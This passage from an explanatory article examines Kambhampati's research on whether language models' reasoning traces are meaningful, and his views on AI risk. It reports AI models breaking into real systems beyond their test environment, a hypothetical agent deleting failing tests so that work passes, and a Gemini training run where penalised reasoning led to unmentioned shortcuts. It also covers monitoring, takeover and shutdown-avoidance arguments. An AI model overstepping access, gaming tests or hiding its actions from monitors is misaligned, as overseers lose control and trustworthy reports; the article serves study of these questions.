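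Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the length of a trace reflects how unfamiliar a problem is more than how hard it is, which fits these small models well. Developers often treat a longer trace as a sign that the model is working harder on a harder problem. Across all the test mazes, the length of the Wilson model's traces had almost no linear correlation with the length of the A* search (0.008). On Wilson mazes alone, the two lengths ranked the mazes in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. That correlation fell to 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes, but the model solved none of those, so there is little reason to expect its traces to end at a sensible point. Stronger evidence comes from a test on 100 grids with no walls around the start or goal. The model solved five of these trivial problems and often wrote until it hit its limit of 32,000 tokens.

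### Word problems that get longer

Kambhampati also worked on a later study, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), in which swapping the traces gave a different result. The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters on artificial school arithmetic problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a marsh and the number of organs of each kind that a manatee has, and the model must work out the number of organs in the marsh. The researchers know which quantities each step should use, so a program can check the working line by line.

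The models trained on problems of up to 15 operations, and the researchers tested them on problems of up to 23. These are the results for the model trained on correct working:

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On 23-operation problems, just over half of the invalid traces that came with correct answers had no errors of form or arithmetic. Their mistakes could be found only by comparing the traces with the problem, and usually involved a step that used the wrong quantity. This happened even though the model was trained only on valid working and had no incentive to hide anything.

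Models trained on swapped working solved 19.9% of the problems with 15 operations, fewer than the 24.7% solved by models trained without any working. On longer problems, the models trained on swapped working did about as well as a program that always answers zero. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a trace matters for generalization, which qualifies the maze result.

They also scrambled the words in the first tenth of each training trace. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace, but it was as accurate as the model trained on unscrambled traces, even on the longest problems. Most of each training trace was still intact, which makes this result less surprising. When they scrambled the first half, accuracy on 15-operation problems fell to 42.9%.

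Models trained on these problems compute only the quantities they need, largely because they learned this from their training examples. Earlier researchers had taken it as a sign of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on examples that computed every quantity, the share of its traces with no unnecessary steps fell from 99.9% to 40.2% on problems with 15 operations.

### A learned addition to the prompt

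If intermediate tokens needn't be reasoning, something else has to explain why they help. Kambhampati suggests that they work as an addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, there is some extra text *PA* (for "prompt augmentation") that makes the model more likely to solve the task than the task description alone:

P(Sol(LLM(*T* + *PA*), *T*)) > P(Sol(LLM(*T*), *T*))

Here LLM(*x*) is what the model writes after the prompt *x*, and Sol(*y*, *T*) means that *y* contains a solution to *T*. Training a reasoning model then amounts to learning a rule that produces a useful *PA* for each task. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that it is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words barely matter.

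Some evidence supports the idea that the added text doesn't have to be readable. Attackers can get around a model's safety training with strings of gibberish. The magazine also describes a 2024 study from New York University in which rows of dots worked in place of a written chain of thought.

As a theory, though, the inequality rules out very little. Someone who thinks that models reason in their intermediate tokens can also accept it, because a correct derivation placed after the question would raise the chance of a correct answer. To be testable, the hypothesis needs a further claim, for example that unreadable additions found by training work as well as readable ones on hard problems. Valmeekam and colleagues call the hypothesis a speculative direction.

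*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) proposes, more specifically, that a language model's tokens drive its computation without explaining it. The paper compares the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, adding one word before each reset. The board has to hold whatever the person needs next, but it won't show the thinking done between resets, and the person may write in a private code. To compute the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, for example, the person could add ten to each number when writing it and subtract ten when reading it. An onlooker would misread the resulting 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, but the method would still work.

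### Sentences that change the answer

If the tokens hold partial results, changing them should change what follows in predictable ways. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 14-billion-parameter version of R1, using 20 responses to hard mathematics questions. For each sentence in a response, they had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. They then compared the final answers, counting only replacements that differed in meaning from the original sentence. Sentences stating a plan or reconsidering an earlier step affected the answers more than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations.

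One question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20. In its thirteenth sentence it switched to converting the number to decimal, and its chance of finishing with the right answer jumped. It got 419,430, which it calculated needs 19 bits. It then pointed out the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and found that the first count had included a leading zero.

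The model carried out the conversion that the thirteenth sentence proposed and used the result to correct its first answer. Kambhampati could reply that the sentence was merely a good cue for retrieving the right text, but the simplest explanation is that the content of the sentences mattered. Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary, and they chose questions that the model gets right between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single sentence can most easily change the outcome. A few sentences can matter a great deal even if many others are padding, so their finding is compatible with a study from Northeastern University and Berkeley, reported by Quanta Magazine, in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answer.

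*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues the opposing side more generally, saying that a model can split a problem into manageable parts and use its own text as a scaffold for further reasoning. Bubeck makes the boldest claim, that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a human would. A long proof is difficult for Kambhampati to explain, since each step depends on earlier ones and irrelevant text seems unlikely to lead to it. Bubeck told the magazine that anyone could check because OpenAI had released the chain of thought, but OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another of its models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely the original text followed the proof.

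Kambhampati told the magazine that he doubts a model describes its reasoning step by step before it answers, because its training would make that much harder than guessing the solution. This is hard to reconcile with his own argument about computing time, which implies that on a large enough problem a model can't produce the answer in one go and has to build on what it has written. On such problems, working in steps is easier than guessing. His claim that the steps needn't be in plain English still holds.

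### Small models and frontier models

The clearest evidence against traces being meaningful comes from models with a few hundred million parameters that were never trained on ordinary language. Frontier models learn from a vast amount of people's written working before anyone trains them to reason, which could lead them to use words in their usual sense. The Qwen3-8B experiment suggests that this matters, although Valmeekam and colleagues say that pretrained models behaved much like their small ones in a companion study of question answering. Puduppully and colleagues say that extrapolating from their models to frontier systems is unwarranted.

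The training method does carry over to frontier models. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful chains of thought. The fall in validity on longer problems is probably the finding most likely to carry over, since frontier models are also given problems unlike those they trained on. Outsiders can rarely study this in frontier models because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't show users the raw chains of thought.

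### How the text affects readers

Kambhampati worries that people will believe wrong answers because the text before the answers sounds thoughtful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with R1's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants judged each answer and earned a bonus for judging correctly. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

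| Shown with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, so if anything the trace helped them. This doesn't support the study's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. False trust, which the study defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and the increase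 of about four percentage points is too small to mean much with groups of this size.

Participants' ratings of the traces support their worry better. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A trace that seemed helpful was therefore poor evidence that the answer was right, though one that seemed unhelpful was a fairly useful warning.

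## Kambhampati on existential risk and AI safety

Kambhampati has said little on record about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. His comments are mostly short interview answers, and the most direct ones date from 2017 to about 2019, years before ChatGPT. They show his view of the fears of that time and should not be taken as his view of the systems of 2026.

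### What he has said about superintelligence

In Arizona State University's *Potential world-changing impacts of artificial intelligence raise promising possibilities and societal challenges* (2017), Kambhampati traced public alarm to Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had warned about machines becoming more powerful than people. "I don't take such a pessimistic view," he said. He expected AI to do a lot of good, but urged people to stay vigilant and work on reducing its unintended consequences.

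A month later Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk* quotes Kambhampati as responding that Musk seemed to focus on "rather far-fetched, super-intelligence take-over scenarios". He didn't object to a few people studying them, but he thought Musk was distorting the public debate. He also said that the Obama administration's 2016 report on AI had left these worries out, though the omission would show little more than what officials found urgent at the time.

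His reason at the time was that AI was narrow. In ASU Now's *The pros and cons of AI* (2018), he said that AI systems could outdo people in small areas but were no match for their general intelligence. He repeated the saying that such a system can find the perfect chess move while the room is on fire.

His fullest answer comes from *Sophia, The Humanoid Robot Is Essentially A Sort Of A Puppet*, an interview that IIITH, a technology institute in Hyderabad, published around the start of 2019. He treats autonomy and intelligence as independent. A ballistic missile is autonomous, because nobody steers it after launch, but it isn't very intelligent. Conversely, an intelligent system can put people's goals ahead of its own.

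Kambhampati said he was "not as worried" about existential risk from AI as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom he said he admired, or the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Russell argues that any system that gets better at achieving its goals will indirectly learn to protect its own survival, and may harm people in the process. Bostrom worries about machines that surpass people in every area. Kambhampati compared the problem to air pollution on Mars, and thought malicious people using existing AI were a more pressing problem.

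This is a view about priorities, and it does not refute Russell's argument. Russell can agree that an intelligent system could defer to people, but he is concerned that training a system to achieve goals may not produce one that does.

In April 2023 Kambhampati signed an open letter with 18 other current, former and incoming presidents of the AAAI. The letter lists errors, bias, threats to privacy, new tools for bad actors and effects on jobs, but doesn't mention extinction. Arizona State University's *What Exactly Are the Dangers Posed by A.I.?* credits him with helping to draft it, and notes that the New York Times linked to it in a story about Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just left Google to warn about the dangers of AI, including that machines will outgrow human control. The letter came first, so it wasn't a reply to him.

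### The harms he stresses

Kambhampati was less optimistic about AI's effect on jobs than about superintelligence. The former chess champion Garry Kasparov had written that AI would free people to develop their creative abilities, and in 2017 Kambhampati called this view "maybe too optimistic". Earlier technologies had created jobs as well as destroying them, but he wasn't certain that AI would do the same. He expected some professions to disappear, and thought radiologists and paralegals were at risk along with truck drivers.

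He sounded calmer two years later. According to SMU's *AI* (2019), a report of a lecture in Singapore, he said that machines can't take over complex tasks and that repetitive jobs are the most exposed to automation, so a nurse is safer than a radiologist. His example has held up better than the rule, since a general-purpose model has now solved the unit distance problem, which is not repetitive work.

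He also worried in 2017 that AI could amplify social biases, social alienation and the concentration of wealth. In the Singapore lecture he blamed biased results mainly on the data. A system trained mostly on Western European data will look for the patterns in that data, and he considers biased data harder to fix than a faulty algorithm.

Synthetic media is the danger he has campaigned on most. In a late 2019 opinion piece for The Hill, *Perception won't be reality, once AI can manipulate what we see*, he described how thieves used a faked voice to steal a quarter of a million dollars from an energy company's chief executive. He expected fakes to become so good that neither people nor software could spot them. People would then have to stop trusting their senses and ask for proof of where a recording came from, such as a cryptographic signature. He thought the short term was the frightening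 part, before people lost the habit of believing what they see. The piece mentions a detection platform from AI Foundation, where he was chief AI officer at the time.

In January 2024, Arizona State University reported that Kambhampati was still giving much the same warning on local television before that year's elections. In June, ASU News' *ASU researchers discuss the implications of deepfakes* (2024) gave the example of a finance worker who had paid out $25 million after a faked video call. Kambhampati still called education "the biggest solution", though he conceded that computer science can't help people who choose to believe things that aren't real.

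He has a related worry about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on other software. In the Hyderabad interview, he said that autonomy is easier to achieve than intelligence. His later research adds weight to this remark, because a language model can issue commands whether or not it has a sound plan.

### From weak reasoning to low risk

One could argue from Kambhampati's research that fears of extinction are misplaced, because a system that can't plan can't take over the world. This argument assumes that models plan badly, that they will continue to, and that a catastrophe requires good planning. Kambhampati doesn't make it in the statements above, most of which predate his group's tests of language models.

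The planning results have already undermined the first two assumptions, since newer models can write far longer valid plans than o1-preview could. Kambhampati's own LLM-Modulo design is also a problem for the argument. If a loop with an external critic can turn an unreliable model into a useful planner, the model's weakness alone doesn't limit what the whole system can do. This matters most in tasks where real-world results provide the feedback, such as breaking into a computer, where the attacker quickly finds out whether an attempt worked.

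An AI system's poor reliability gives some protection against a catastrophe that requires a long plan, but very little against one that requires a single success in many attempts. Suppose that a takeover needs 100 steps, that every step has to work, and that each works 99% of the time. The chance that all of them work is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, unless the system can notice and repair its mistakes. Now suppose that an agent needs only one success, has a 5% chance at each attempt and can make 50 independent attempts. Its chance of succeeding is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

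The fear that an AI system will hide its aims, gather resources for months and then seize control depends most on long-range planning. Bostrom's worry about machines that surpass people in every area also assumes good planning, since planning is one of those areas. So does a 2023 warning that Hinton co-wrote and Common Dreams quoted, about companies developing "systems that can plan, act in the world, and pursue goals". If AI systems were weak at planning, that would be a reason to discount all three concerns until they improved.

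Russell's argument doesn't require a model to plan for its own survival, because a model could learn to avoid being switched off if systems that do so score better in training. In deliberate misuse, a person can supply the plan, and the AI system only has to be good at the parts that person finds difficult. An accident may only require someone to give an error-prone system access to something important.

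The physicist Michael Nielsen gives probably the best reply to sceptics, building on the case of misuse. He argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would bring, including by making dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not a machine ever escapes control. In his view, many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue machine implausible.

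Kambhampati already accepts part of this, because he worries most about malicious users. If AI made it much easier for a small group to create a disease that could kill most of humanity, his worry would become an existential one. To resist that conclusion, he would have to argue that AI will never help such groups that much, or that defences will keep up. In 2018 he expressed confidence in defences, predicting that everyone would have "personal guardian AI agents", but he didn't explain why defenders would stay ahead. Nielsen's argument also has a gap, because it covers what superintelligence would make possible but not how soon anyone will build it. Evidence about what models can and can't do is relevant to that timing, and recent evidence has mostly favoured the people who expected fast progress.

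### Models that entered real systems

In 2026 several AI models caused trouble that required only capability and recklessness. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

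These incidents fit Kambhampati's old remark about "stupid autonomy" quite well. The models weren't trying to get rid of humanity, and none of the four cases required a months-long plan. But the incidents also show why weak reasoning offers little protection, since the models were skilled enough to break in, and a model that weighed the evidence better might have stopped.

A break-in is still far from extinction, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI could soon get part of the way there. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that he said in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The four incidents don't establish this forecast.

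Amodei's plan called on governments around the world as well as companies. Kambhampati has opposed putting one organisation in charge of the rules. He told Analytics India Magazine that the world has no global policy for electricity and doesn't need one for AI, and that countries should be free to experiment. The comparison is weak for agents like these, because an electrical fault usually stays within one region's grid, while an agent with an internet connection can reach computers in any country.

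### Reading a model's text for warning signs

Kambhampati warns against relying on reading a model's intermediate tokens to catch dangerous behaviour early, for the same reasons he gives against treating the tokens as thoughts. He would rather check the model's decisions directly.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. Someone reading the agent's text can catch this if the agent first writes that it will delete them, but the text looks harmless if it says only that the agent is tidying up the files. A direct check that compares the test files before and after will find the deletion in both cases.

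The maze and word-problem experiments give some support to this preference because they showed that correct answers can follow invalid traces. Innocent-looking text is therefore weak evidence that a model is behaving well.

Supporters of monitoring can accept all of that. They reply that the text can be useful without being a complete record of the model's computation, as long as it reveals misbehaviour often enough to be worth reading. A model working on a long task also has to write down some of what it will need later, which makes it harder to keep everything out of the text. They expect that further training may make the text less revealing, and want to use it while it is still informative. Anthropic's assessment suggests what would be lost without it. A log of commands can show that a model entered a real system, but it would be hard to tell from the log alone that the model had noticed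 signs that the system was real and discounted them.

Google accidentally tested both positions. Its October 2026 report, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop did not show that it was taking fewer. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

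Kambhampati can point out that training made the model's text look better by separating it from what the model did. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because it had some way to detect them without relying on the model's own account, which is the kind of direct check he recommends. But before the penalty, the share of unmentioned shortcuts was less than a third as high, so the text was a useful warning until the training damaged it, as supporters of monitoring say.

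The result is a good reason not to train models on how their reasoning looks, but it gives little reason to stop reading that reasoning. Direct checks are also limited, because they cover only what someone thought to specify. The boundary around Anthropic's test environment was an external safeguard, and it failed because of a human mistake. A program that inspected every outgoing connection would probably have stopped the models, but someone would have had to set it up for a test that was supposed to have none.
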